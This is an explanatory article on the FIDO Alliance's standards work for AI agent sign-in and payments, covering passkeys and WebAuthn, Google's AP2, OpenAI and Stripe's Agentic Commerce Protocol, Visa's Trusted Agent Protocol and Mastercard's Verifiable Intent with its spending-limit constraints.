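# The FIDO Alliance's standards work on AI agent authentication and payments

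## How passkeys work and why an AI agent does not fit them

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, announced that its members would write shared standards for AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as signing in or buying. One working group deals with agents that sign in, and another deals with agents that pay, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Both groups face the difficulty that website operators and banks want a sign that a person is present, while an agent is most useful when the person is elsewhere.

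The FIDO (Fast Identity Online) Alliance was founded in July 2012. According to NDTV, its original aim was to make then-incompatible strong sign-in technologies work with one another. Its best-known result is the passkey, a sign-in credential made of a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user's device or credential manager and works for only one site.

The FIDO Alliance's board-level members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard, Visa and several large American banks, and its government members include the US standards institute NIST. OpenAI's logo is now on the board-level list too. The companies that make the phones and browsers, the companies that carry card payments and at least two companies that build agents therefore all belong to the alliance.

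The Alliance mainly publishes technical specifications and certifies products, which means checking that a given phone, security key or server follows the specification. Shikiar, its chief executive, argues that standards are worth little without certification. Certification grew slowly at first. Shamas (2026), the Alliance's marketing chief, recalls just over 100 certified products in 2016. The Alliance shares the specification work for passkeys with the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes web technology. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, defines how a website requests a passkey from a browser. A companion FIDO protocol covers communication between the device running the browser and a separate one, such as a USB key. WebAuthn became a web standard in 2019. Its third version became final on 25 August 2026, and a first draft of the fourth followed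 three weeks later.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys are in use worldwide, based on public data and its own deployment records. The previous autumn, Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use* gave a figure of 3 billion for consumer accounts. Both are counts of passkeys, not users, and one user has a separate passkey for each site. In a survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries that accompanied the May estimate, 75% had enabled at least one passkey and 49% used them regularly when they could. Shamas extends the 49% to nearly half the world's population, but an online survey in ten countries cannot support that claim.

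Most sign-ins still do not use passkeys, even at large services that adopted them early. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) pooled figures from companies such as Amazon, Google, PayPal and TikTok. According to Biometric Update's summary, 93% of accounts could use a passkey, 36% of those had one, and 26% of all sign-ins used one. The rest of the web is probably behind these early adopters. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reported that passkey sign-ins had doubled in data from the password manager Dashlane, but still judged the pace too slow. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, described a survey of security professionals by Yubico and Okta in which 87% knew about passkeys and 43% still signed in to work with a password. An agent using the web in late 2026 will therefore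 still encounter many sites that ask for a password.

### Hashes and signatures

Passkeys and the payment protocols rest on the same two tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that WebAuthn uses, gives 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole film. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so a hash can stand in for a long document when checking whether two copies match.

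A digital signature needs two keys that software generates together. The private key is kept secret, but anyone can have the public key, which is of no practical help in working out the private one. Software computes the signature, which is a value, from a message and the private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the holder of the private key produced this signature for exactly this message. If someone alters even one character of the message afterwards, the check fails.

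A valid signature shows only that something with access to the private key processed the exact bytes it covers. Whether a person read those bytes or intended to approve them depends on how the device guards the key and what the screen displayed at the time.

### Registration and sign-in, step by step

Suppose a user wants a passkey for a bank at the address bank.example. WebAuthn calls the device or program that holds the keys an authenticator. It may be a chip in a phone or laptop, a credential manager or a USB security key. Registration goes like this:

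1. The user, often already signed in with a password, asks for a passkey. The bank's server generates a challenge, a string of random bytes that it will use only once, and sends it to the browser. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, so that nobody can guess it.
2. The browser checks that the page belongs to the domain for which it requests the passkey. It then passes the request to the authenticator.
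3. The authenticator asks the user for a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. It makes this comparison itself, and the bank never receives the fingerprint.
4. The authenticator generates a new key pair, stores the private key together with the domain bank.example, and returns the public key.
5. The server checks that the reply contains its challenge and the right web address, and files the public key under the user's account.

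At the next visit the bank has to find out whether the same private key is at the other end:

1. The server sends a fresh challenge.
2. The browser writes a short record, the client data. It contains the purpose (a sign-in), the challenge and the origin, which is the address of the page that made the request. The browser fills in the origin, and neither the user nor the page can change it.
3. The authenticator looks for a private key that belongs to the domain and asks for the fingerprint or PIN again.
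4. The authenticator writes its own record. This holds a hash of the domain, one bit for "user present" (somebody touched the device), one bit for "user verified" (the fingerprint or PIN matched) and a counter. It then signs this record together with a hash of the client data.
5. The server goes through the fields one by one: purpose, challenge, origin, domain, presence bit and, if the bank insists on it, verification bit. Last, it checks the signature with the public key on file.

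With $a$ for the authenticator's record, $c$ for the client data and $sk$ for the private key, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(a \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA256}(c)\big)$$

where $\|$ means that one string follows the other. The server accepts only if $\sigma$ verifies against the stored public key and every field in $a$ and $c$ has the value it expects. The counter is a weaker signal. If it fails to rise between sign-ins, someone may have copied the key, though W3C notes that a malfunction can have the same effect.

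A criminal can copy the bank's page to bank-secure.example and lure the user there. If the user types a password into the fake page, the criminal can enter it on the real one. The same attack works with one-time codes if the criminal enters them before they expire. It fails with passkeys because the browser will not let a page at bank-secure.example request the passkey for bank.example. The authenticator therefore never looks for the key, and the criminal receives nothing to use on the real page.

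Even if a faulty authenticator signs anyway and the criminal has relayed a genuine challenge from the bank, the bank's server rejects the sign-in because the client data contains the fake site's origin, bank-secure.example. If the criminal edits the origin, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Replaying an earlier sign-in fails because it contains an old challenge, and breaking into the bank's server yields only public keys, which can't be used to sign in. Specialists call a sign-in method phishing-resistant when it gives a fake site nothing it can reuse at the real one.

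Two limits of this protection matter for agents. First, W3C warns that malicious code running on the genuine site can undo any of these guarantees. Second, the signature covers only the sign-in. Once the check succeeds, the server typically sets a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser returns with each later request to identify the user. An ordinary passkey signature covers a random challenge, an address and a few status bits, but no payment amount, shop or instruction.

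### Selective disclosure and OAuth

A plain signature covers a whole document, so anyone checking it needs the whole document, which is awkward when several companies each need a different part. Selective disclosure lets the holder of a signed credential show a verifier only some of its fields, and the verifier can still check the signature.

A receipt might have three fields: the item (a blood-pressure monitor), the price (60 euros) and the delivery address. The shop generates a separate random string, called a salt, for each field and hashes the field together with its salt. It then signs the list of three hashes and gives the buyer the signed list, the fields and the salts. If the buyer's bank needs proof of the price, the buyer sends it the signed list, the price and the price's salt. The bank hashes the price with its salt, finds the result on the list and checks the shop's signature.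 It learns the price and that two other fields exist.

Without the salts, the bank could hash every item in the shop's catalogue until one matched. W3C gives the same warning about usernames and e-mail addresses, because hashing alone does not hide a value that someone can guess. Even with salts, two companies that receive different fields can compare the signed lists and see that they come from the same receipt.

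OAuth is an older and much more common standard for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. If a travel app needs to read a user's calendar, it sends the user to the calendar service's own sign-in page, where the user signs in, reviews the requested permissions, such as "read events", and approves them. The service then issues an access token, a string that the app attaches to its requests. The token covers only the approved permissions and usually expires, and the user can cancel the access later without changing a password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, names this consent step as the main way consumer agents obtain authority. South finds that it works well within one organization while the user is present, but less well when agents cross organizations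 or pass work to other agents.

### The parties to a card payment

An online card payment involves several companies besides the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the buyer, or cardholder, the card. The processor handles the transaction for the merchant and the merchant's bank. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the cardholder's side and the merchant's side and sets the rules.

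When the cardholder presses the button, the merchant sends the card details and the amount to the processor. The processor forwards them over the network to the issuer, which checks the available funds, estimates the risk of fraud, and approves or declines the payment within seconds. Sometimes the issuer first asks the cardholder to confirm in a banking app. The merchant receives the money later, minus fees.

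A cardholder who does not recognize a purchase can dispute it with the issuer, which may then reverse the payment. To contest the reversal, the merchant needs evidence that the cardholder agreed to the purchase. Today that evidence is mostly circumstantial, such as the usual device, the usual delivery address or a confirmation in the app. The issuer generally sees the card number, merchant and amount, but not how anyone decided on the purchase.

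### What breaks when software acts for the user

On Monday a user tells an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale on Thursday night, for no more than 200 euros in total. On Thursday the agent opens the ticket site, which requires a passkey. The agent cannot continue because the authenticator needs the user's fingerprint, and the user is asleep.

The agent could wake the user to approve the purchase. That may be acceptable for one pair of tickets, but not for a large number of requests. South expects users with dozens of agents to get so many requests that they start approving them by reflex, and calls this consent fatigue. W3C's definition of user consent requires the user to read and understand the prompt, but the authenticator sets the same bit whether the user decided carefully or tapped by reflex in the middle of the night.

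The agent could also have its own software authenticator that never asks for a touch or fingerprint. W3C allows software authenticators, and even keys stored on a server, but makes every authenticator responsible for acting only with the user's consent. A program might not follow that rule. W3C even defines virtual authenticators for testing websites, on which a test script can switch the "user verified" result on. An authenticator of that sort can produce a valid signature with the presence bit set when no person was present. A site can ask for evidence of the authenticator's type at registration, but W3C permits an authenticator to supply none.

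More likely, the user gives the agent a way into the account, such as by pasting a password into its chat window if the ticket site still accepts passwords. This defeats most of the purpose of passkeys. Another company now has a password that opens the whole account, including saved cards and the page for changing the e-mail address, and the user can revoke that access only by changing the password.

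The user can also sign in and leave the agent in charge of the open browser. The agent never holds the password, but it can use the session to do nearly everything the user can do on the site. South cites OpenAI's Operator, which works a browser much as a person would, as an example of an agent whose actions are hard for a site to distinguish from the user's own. Agents that use a programming interface are often hard to distinguish too, because many services log their requests exactly as if the user had made them.

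Sites that detect automated traffic tend to block it, which stops bots that scrape pages or abuse accounts but also stops agents sent by paying customers.

Even with a perfect sign-in, neither the ticket site nor the issuer would receive the 200-euro limit, because it exists only in the conversation between the user and the agent. South traces the problem to the form of the instruction. A click on a labelled button is a clear act that a company can record, but an agent may have to decide from a scanned invoice and a spoken sentence how much the user meant to allow.

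The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* similarly says that services have no consistent way to verify what the user intended or which agent they are dealing with, and that users may have to expose their credentials. Shikiar says every login was designed to answer "are you who you say you are?" at a single moment.

Passkeys are designed for direct human interaction, and the April announcement also describes existing authorization models this way. That is too sweeping, because OAuth exists to let software act for an absent user without the user's password. But OAuth permissions usually lack detail. A typical one is "read events" or "make payments", and few services offer one as specific as "two tickets for this concert, 200 euros at most, this week only".

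It helps to pull apart what a service would have to find out before it let the agent buy the tickets:

1. Who is the user?
2. Which agent is acting?
3. What did the user allow this agent to do?

The first two questions concern authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. The third concerns authorization, which establishes what that party may do. When a person shops alone, a single sign-in more or less settles all three, because there is no agent and people are normally free to spend their own money as they like. Once a user delegates, granting an agent limited authority to act for them, each question needs its own answer, and answering one does little to answer the others.

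The ticket purchase can go wrong at each point separately. A thief with a stolen password can instruct a reputable agent. A rogue program that has copied an access token can act for a genuine user, within limits the user set for a different agent. The right agent, working for the right user, can misread the request and spend 400 euros. A passkey protects strongly against the thief but can't prevent the 400 euro mistake, because the ticket site has no limit to compare the price with. To prevent it, the site or the issuer needs a limit it can read, with proof that the limit came from the user.

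## Autumn 2025: the first protocols for agents that shop and pay

Three protocols for shopping agents appeared between 16 September and 14 October 2025, first from Google, then from OpenAI and Stripe, and then from Visa. The FIDO Alliance announced its own work on agents about half a year later. Google's protocol deals mainly with proving that the user approved the purchase, OpenAI and Stripe's with getting the order and payment to the merchant, and Visa's with identifying the agent to the merchant.

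### AP2 version 0.1

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September with the backing of more than 60 merchants and financial institutions, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025). The backers included American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Visa was not on the initial list, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*.

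The central object in AP2 is the mandate, a signed digital object stating what an agent may buy or pay. The first AP2 specification defines three kinds:

- The intent mandate records what the user wants. The agent writes it and the user signs it, typically with a key held in the hardware of their device. It can list products or categories, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time. It also contains the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language.
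- The cart mandate records one finished purchase, with the exact items, the delivery address, the amount and the payment method. The merchant generates it and the user signs it.
- The payment mandate is for the card network and the issuer. It must always disclose that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Further details from the other mandates can follow if the user consents.

Version 0.1 supported purchases made with the user present and "pull" payments such as cards, where the merchant's side collects the money. Google's roadmap left purchases made in the user's absence to later versions, along with full support for "push" payments such as bank transfers, where the buyer's side sends the money. The launch publicity described a broader scope. Weiss (2025) reported in *Google releases AI payments protocol that includes support for stablecoins* that the protocol also handled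 stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar.

If the user who wants concert tickets is awake and at hand, a purchase under version 0.1 goes roughly like this:

1. The user describes the purchase. The agent repeats it back as an intent mandate, and the user confirms.
2. The agent sends the intent mandate to the ticket site's own agent, which puts together a cart. The site needs the delivery address by this point, because the price has to be final.
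3. The ticket site signs the cart. The signature must come from the merchant itself, not from its AI agent, and it commits the merchant to fulfil the order at that price.
4. The agent shows the user the cart, and the user picks a card. The user's credentials provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies a token that stands in for the card number.
5. The agent drafts the payment mandate and sends the user to a trusted screen on their device. The user checks the purchase there and approves it, and the device signs.
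6. The agent passes the signed payment mandate to the wallet and to the merchant. The merchant's processor presents it to the wallet to get the card credentials.
7. The processor asks the issuer to approve the payment, with the payment mandate attached. The issuer can approve, decline, or ask the user to confirm in the banking app.

The documentation was slightly inconsistent about which mandate the user signs. In the text, the user signs the cart mandate, but in the sample code only the merchant signs it, and the user's authorization is in the payment mandate.

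Google had also sketched how purchases would work when the user is away. The user signs the intent mandate in advance, and no cart mandate is needed. In the specification's example, a user wants two tickets for a Las Vegas show, as close to the stage as possible, for at most 1,000 dollars. The merchant finds three seating options that fit. It can call the user back to choose one, or it can sell the cheapest tickets that meet the description. So the merchant has to interpret part of the mandate, since a computer cannot check "as close as possible" the way it can check a price. AP2 version 0.2 later replaced this design with mandates that stay open while the agent searches and close on a particular purchase.

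The mandates are also meant as evidence in disputes. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart anyway, the signed cart shows blue shoes, which supports the merchant's case. If the agent buys blue shoes without asking, comparing the intent mandate with the order reveals the mistake. Google presents this as guidance only, since each payment network writes its own liability rules. The evidence is much weaker when a criminal has taken over the user's account, because the criminal may also be able to produce valid mandates. In that case, the specification relies instead on analysing how the session and the signing took place.

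Two large gaps remained. Merchants and wallets had to use manually maintained lists to decide which agents to trust until a better method was available. Nobody had settled who would issue users' public keys or vouch for them, though issuers, card networks and governments were all candidates. Until someone vouches for the keys, a merchant can verify that a certain key signed a cart without knowing whose key it is.

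### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), published the same day, introduced Instant Checkout, which used the protocol to let ChatGPT users in the United States buy single items from American sellers on Etsy without leaving the chat. More than a million merchants on the shop platform Shopify were to follow.

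Under ACP the merchant keeps its own checkout system and opens it to the chat assistant. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* describes the exchange:

1. ChatGPT opens a checkout session on the merchant's server and sends the list of items, with the address if it has one.
2. The merchant returns the complete cart, including tax, delivery options and the total. These figures are authoritative, and ChatGPT displays them to the user.
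3. Whenever the user changes something, ChatGPT sends the change and receives a complete new cart. In one example, switching from standard to express delivery raises the total from 4.30 to 8.30 dollars.
4. The user presses "Buy". ChatGPT sends a payment token, and the merchant charges it through its usual processor and returns an order number.

Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token that works for one merchant and one cart total, so the merchant never needs the card number from ChatGPT. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* sets the general rules, which tie each token to a maximum amount and currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Every token is currently for one-time use. Someone who copied the token for a 200-euro ticket order could not spend it at an electronics shop, and the ticket site could not use it to charge 400 euros.

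These limits protect the payment after the user has decided, but do little to protect the decision itself. If ChatGPT shows the wrong concert and the user presses "Buy", the token will pay for it. The merchant also receives no signature from the user. ChatGPT's requests carry a key and a signature that identify the service, but only OpenAI has a record of the user pressing the button. In a dispute, the merchant would have to rely on that record to show that the user approved the purchase, whereas with an AP2 cart mandate the merchant could show the approval directly.

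OpenAI did not need a signed instruction because its users confirmed each step, which also meant that the agent did little. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called the phrase "agentic commerce" premature because a person still found the product and clicked the button.

OpenAI has since scaled back the original product. Its guidance now recommends that most developers link to the merchant's own checkout page, and OpenAI offers payment inside ChatGPT only to selected marketplaces, as a beta. The protocol has continued despite that change, and Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation lists Meta as a third company behind it.

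### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Shops were blocking their customers' agents along with unwanted bots, and Visa (2025) announced its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October to prevent this. Visa cited Adobe data showing that AI-driven traffic to American retail sites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year. Growth that steep usually starts from a small base, so the figure is a poor measure of how much shopping the agents did. Visa built the protocol with Cloudflare, whose servers filter traffic for many websites, and took comments from Microsoft, Shopify, Stripe and other companies.

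The protocol relies on Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard by which a bot signs its web requests. Until then websites had mostly recognized bots by their network address and by the name the program gave for itself, and a program can fake both. With Visa's protocol, the developer of an agent first registers with Visa, which publishes the agent's public key in a directory. The agent then attaches a signature to its requests. In the example that Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, give for Cloudflare, the signature amounts to

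$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(\text{site} \,\|\, \text{path} \,\|\, t_1 \,\|\, t_2 \,\|\, \text{key ID} \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{tag}\big)$$

leaving out the name of the algorithm. Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times at which the signature begins and ceases to be valid, one hour apart in the example. The nonce is a value that the agent uses only once. The tag states whether the agent is browsing or paying.

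The merchant, or Cloudflare on its behalf, then makes these checks:

1. It reads the key ID and fetches the matching public key from Visa's directory, unless it already has a copy.
2. It confirms that the current time lies between $t_1$ and $t_2$.
3. It looks up the nonce among those it has recently seen. If the nonce is there, somebody is replaying an old request.
4. It reads the tag, so that a shop can, for instance, treat browsing and paying agents differently.
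5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the public key.

Much of this resembles a passkey sign-in. The signature covers the site's address, so a fake shop cannot pass it on to a real one, and the nonce serves a similar purpose to a passkey's challenge. But the private key belongs to the agent's developer and nobody has to touch a sensor, so the agent can identify itself while its user is asleep.

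Visa's announcement lists "agent intent" among the things an agent can convey. This means that a registered agent wants to look at or buy a product, whereas intent in AP2 is what the user wants and has signed. If an agent has misread the user's instructions and is about to spend 400 euros, its signatures will still be valid. Separate fields can indicate whether the shop already knows the customer and can carry payment details, but the announcement describes no field for the user's limits.

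Visa promised merchants "no-code functionality", which is a fair description for shops that let Cloudflare do the checking. Shops that do their own checking have to reconstruct the signed text and verify it, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that they may also need to connect to Visa's developer systems.

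### The three questions

The table sets the protocols of autumn 2025 against the three questions that a service has to settle before it lets an agent buy.

| | AP2 version 0.1 | Agentic Commerce Protocol | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | Partly: the user's device signs, but nobody has settled who vouches for the key | Partly: the chat service passes on the buyer's details | Partly: the agent can pass on data that help the shop recognize a customer |
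| Which agent is acting? | Left to hand-maintained lists of approved agents | The merchant recognizes the chat service by its key and chooses which services to accept | Yes: a signature from a registered agent |
| What did the user allow? | Yes for a finished cart; advance limits only sketched | One payment, up to a maximum, at one merchant; no signature from the user | Not covered, beyond whether the agent is browsing or paying |

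The three protocols compete less than their launch dates suggest. An agent could identify itself to a shop with Visa's signature, place the order through ACP and attach an AP2 mandate as proof of approval. Visa said it wanted its protocol to complement ACP. But even together, the three would not have let an agent buy the concert tickets overnight in a way that the bank could check. That requires a signed spending limit, which in autumn 2025 existed only in Google's plans.

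### What identity specialists found missing

In an October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, South discussed both AP2 and Web Bot Auth and considered them useful for particular problems. South was mostly concerned with other problems, which arise when agents work for a long time, across several companies, or through other agents.

South's first demand is that agents stop impersonating their users. An access token should identify both the user who granted authority and the agent using it. OAuth can already be extended to do this, and a shop's log would then show that the agent bought the tickets and for whom.

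It gets harder when agents hire other agents. Suppose the user gives a travel agent 1,000 euros for a weekend away, and the travel agent leaves the concert to a ticket agent with a limit of 200. The ticket site needs to trace the ticket agent's authority all the way back to the user. Each step should also only ever narrow the permissions:

$$P_{\text{ticket agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{travel agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{user}}$$

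Some token formats let an agent make a narrower copy of its own token without contacting the company that issued it. This is quick and works between companies that share no central server, but the copies are hard to revoke. If the user dismisses the travel agent on Wednesday, the ticket agent may still hold a working token on Thursday, because no server has a record of the copy. South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem and suggests limiting the damage by making tokens valid for a fixed number of operations. ACP's one-time payment tokens already work this way, though they cover only the payment.

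When an agent comes across a shop that neither it nor its user has dealt with before, South proposes that it pause and send an approval request to the user's phone through an existing OpenID standard, which lets the user answer later. This is sensible, but if the user is asleep, tickets may sell out before they answer. South also found no popular protocol for an agent that works for a team whose members have different permissions.

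Speakers at Authenticate 2025, the FIDO Alliance's own conference, raised some of the same points that autumn. In the FIDO Alliance's account, Pamela Dingle, Microsoft's director of identity standards, argued that companies need to ask more than who authenticates an agent. A company may have many agents in different systems, each with its own identifier, and administrators often cannot see the full chain of actions. Dingle proposed also authenticating the source and context of a task, using what she called "blueprints" and "task masters". This goes further than Visa's protocol, where a valid signature identifies a registered agent but not who set the task.

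Two IBM engineers, An Ho and Shane Weeden, discussed how a thief can copy a session cookie or an access token after a sign-in. They presented two techniques that tie the cookie or token to a private key, so that a copy is useless without the key. Their talk was about sign-ins in general, but the same techniques would stop a rogue program from using another agent's token.

Digital credentials took up more of the final day than agents did. Lee Campbell, who leads identity and authentication for Android at Google, said the FIDO Alliance was moving into that field and praised its "exceptional job at execution". AP2's mandates are digital credentials of this general kind, so the alliance was already starting to work on the technology that Google would later hand over to it.

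### The risk of fragmentation

Several of the companies that published protocols also warned against having too many. Google said in its launch post, as quoted by Payments Dive, that AP2 would help "to prevent a fragmented ecosystem". The AP2 specification says fragmentation could leave agents working only with certain shops, merchants paying for one integration after another, and banks unable to compare signs of fraud across agents. Stripe argued that businesses could not realistically maintain a connection to every agent. South was more concerned about identity, because Microsoft, Okta and others were selling their own systems for identifying agents, and these systems had limited ability to work together. Every additional system also brings its own security weaknesses.

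A shared protocol reduces the work of connecting agents to shops. Ten agents and 1,000 shops need 10,000 separate connections if each pair connects individually, but only 1,010 implementations if all of them use one protocol. If everybody has to support three competing protocols, the number rises to 3,030, which is still far below 10,000, so a few competing protocols would be inconvenient but manageable overall. A large retailer could handle the extra work, but a small shop would probably support one protocol and lose the customers whose agents use another.

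The protocols partly overlapped from the start. Mastercard backed AP2 and also had its own Agent Pay, which uses the same kind of signed requests as Visa's protocol. Yet Visa and Mastercard set up separate directories of approved agents, so an agent had to register twice to be recognized by both. Visa said it would work closely with standards bodies, including the OpenID Foundation and EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments. Google went further the following April and gave up ownership of AP2. It explained in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the transfer would keep the protocol "platform-agnostic".

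## March 2026: Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user allowed

On 5 March 2026 Mastercard and Google published Verifiable Intent, a format for signed spending limits, which AP2 had only sketched the previous autumn. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, argued in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that tapping a card or clicking "buy" used to show every party what the customer had chosen. An agent may pay days after the customer gave it instructions, so the merchant and the bank can no longer infer the choice from the click.

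Verifiable Intent defines what a signed instruction contains, who signs it and how another company checks it. It does not move money or place orders. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer in which companies create and share the user's authorization, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. Mastercard and Google matched the format to AP2 but meant it to work with other payment protocols too.

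Mastercard maintains version 0.1, a draft, in a public repository under an open-source licence, with sample code in Python. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the overview there, sets out the design. By 20 April the repository had 47 stars (a kind of bookmark), 11 copies and 21 open issues, which is modest for a project with such large sponsors. A programmer, Sarg, added the format to ZeroClaw, an agent program, as early as 20 March, with 44 automated tests. The notes on that change correct a "hallucinated" web address for the original project, so an AI model probably wrote some of the code.

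Adyen, Checkout.com, Fiserv, Getnet and Worldpay, which process payments for merchants, endorsed the format in Mastercard's announcement. Their merchants could use the signed record as evidence in disputes.

### Three layers of signatures

Each part of Verifiable Intent is an SD-JWT, a signed text record that uses salted hashes to support selective disclosure. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) is a draft standard that uses the same format for digital credentials in general, not just payments. Mastercard says Verifiable Intent's design contains "no novel cryptography".

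The design chains together up to three of these records. Each record except the last contains the public key of whoever may sign the next one, so a verifier that trusts the first signer can check every signature in the chain.

| Layer | Who signs | Who may sign the next layer | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the person and the card | Credential provider | The user's device | About a year |
| 2: instructions for an exact purchase | The user's device | No next layer | About 15 minutes |
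| 2: instructions that set limits | The user's device | The agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3: the agent's purchase | The agent | No next layer | About 5 minutes |

The credential provider in layer 1 could be the bank that issued the card. Its record contains identity details such as an e-mail address, the last four digits of the card number, the card network and the public key of the user's device. By signing the record, the provider vouches that the holder of that key may use that card. AP2 version 0.1 had left open who would vouch for users' keys, and Verifiable Intent assigns this to the credential provider. The specification does not cover how the provider checks the person or obtains the key, so a careless provider could vouch for the key on a thief's phone, and every later signature would still verify.

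Layer 2 holds the user's instructions in two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom. If the user is delegating the decision, both mandates must contain the same agent's public key, which prevents one agent from assembling the order while another spends the money.

The FIDO Alliance says the user must confirm the intent to pay with a biometric step, such as a fingerprint, before the agent can complete a purchase. For the concert tickets, the user can give the fingerprint on Monday, when signing the 200-euro limit, and the agent signs with its own key on Thursday night. This helps only with the payment, so the agent still can't buy the tickets if the site requires a passkey to sign in.

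The agent creates layer 3 after it finds something to buy. It signs two records, one for the card network with the final payment details and one for the merchant with the final order. Both carry the agent's public key.

Written as a chain, with $\mathrm{Signed}_{sk}$ for a record signed with the private key $sk$, and $H$ for a hash, the layers are, in simplified form,

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_1 &= \mathrm{Signed}_{sk_P}(\text{person},\ \text{card},\ pk_U)\\
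L_2 &= \mathrm{Signed}_{sk_U}(H(L_1),\ \text{limits},\ pk_A)\\
L_3 &= \mathrm{Signed}_{sk_A}(H(L_2),\ \text{final purchase})
\end{aligned}
$$

where $P$ is the credential provider, $U$ the user's device, $A$ the agent, and $pk$ a public key.

More specific records have shorter lifetimes. A user who signs on Monday for a sale on Thursday is well within the 30-day limit. For a sale six weeks away, the user would have to sign again before the sale, and a standing grocery order would need at least 13 signatures a year. Signing repeatedly is a nuisance, but the limit also means that an instruction the user has forgotten stops working within 30 days.

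The chain allows for only one agent. Mastercard describes delegation from the provider to the user and from the user to the agent, but no further layer that would let a travel agent, for example, pass part of its authority to a ticket agent. South had asked for that kind of traceable hand-over.

### Immediate and autonomous mode

In immediate mode, the user sees the finished order and signs it. Mastercard's example is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". Layer 2 contains the final order and payment details, and there is no layer 3. The agent only forwards what the user has signed. The record contains no agent key because the agent never receives authority of its own.

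In autonomous mode, the user signs limits, such as "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". The agent chooses the products, creates the order and signs layer 3. Mastercard suggests this mode for delegated shopping, automatic restocking and waiting for a price to fall before buying.

Immediate mode does roughly what the cart mandate did in AP2 version 0.1. Fourez says it "confirms the consumer was present" and approved the cart. That is a little too strong, because the signature proves only that the cart was signed with the key on the user's device, and the specification does not cover key management.

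Autonomous mode is the more important addition. In Google's earlier sketch, the merchant had to interpret wishes such as "as close to the stage as possible". In Verifiable Intent, the limits are separate fields that a computer can compare with the order, and none of the known types of limit can express such a preference. The agent would pick the seats itself, and a verifier would check only the merchant, the items and the price.

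Fourez says the record lets merchants judge whether to ask for further confirmation before completing an autonomous purchase. If a ticket site always asked, users would again have to wake at night to confirm purchases, so the benefit depends partly on how many merchants accept the signed limits as sufficient.

### The eight constraint types

A constraint is a machine-readable limit in a mandate. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposal for extending the format, sorts the existing constraints into two groups. The checkout group covers allowed merchants and line items, the individual entries in an order. The payment group covers allowed payees, amounts, budgets, recurrence and a reference that links mandates. That makes seven, whereas Sarg's code has eight types, probably because it splits recurrence into two, one for subscriptions and one for agents that buy repeatedly.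 AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a constraint of the second kind, called "agent recurrence".

The table gives each type a made-up value from the concert example.

| Constraint | What it limits | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Which shops may sell | The official ticket site |
| Line items | What may be in the order | Two tickets for this concert |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money | The company that runs the ticket site |
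| Amount | The size of one payment | Between 0 and 200 euros |
| Budget | The total of all payments | 500 euros |
| Recurrence | A repeating charge | A fan-club fee of 5 euros a month |
| Agent recurrence | Repeated use by the agent | At most three purchases |
| Reference | Which checkout mandate the payment belongs to | The hash of Monday's checkout mandate |

Merchant and payee are often the same company, but on a marketplace the seller and the recipient of the payment can differ.

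The amount, the budget and the number of purchases work together. If the agent makes $n$ payments of $x_1, \dots, x_n$ under one mandate, with a minimum $m$ and maximum $M$ per payment, a budget $B$ and at most $N$ purchases, all of these must hold:

$$m \le x_i \le M \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \le B, \qquad n \le N$$

With the values in the table, three purchases of 180 euros each would satisfy the limits on the size and number of payments. Together they come to 540 euros, which exceeds the limit on total spending, so the third must fail. A verifier can detect this only if it has a record of the first two. A ticket site has no record of what the agent has spent at other shops, so the card network or the issuer is the natural place to keep the running total.

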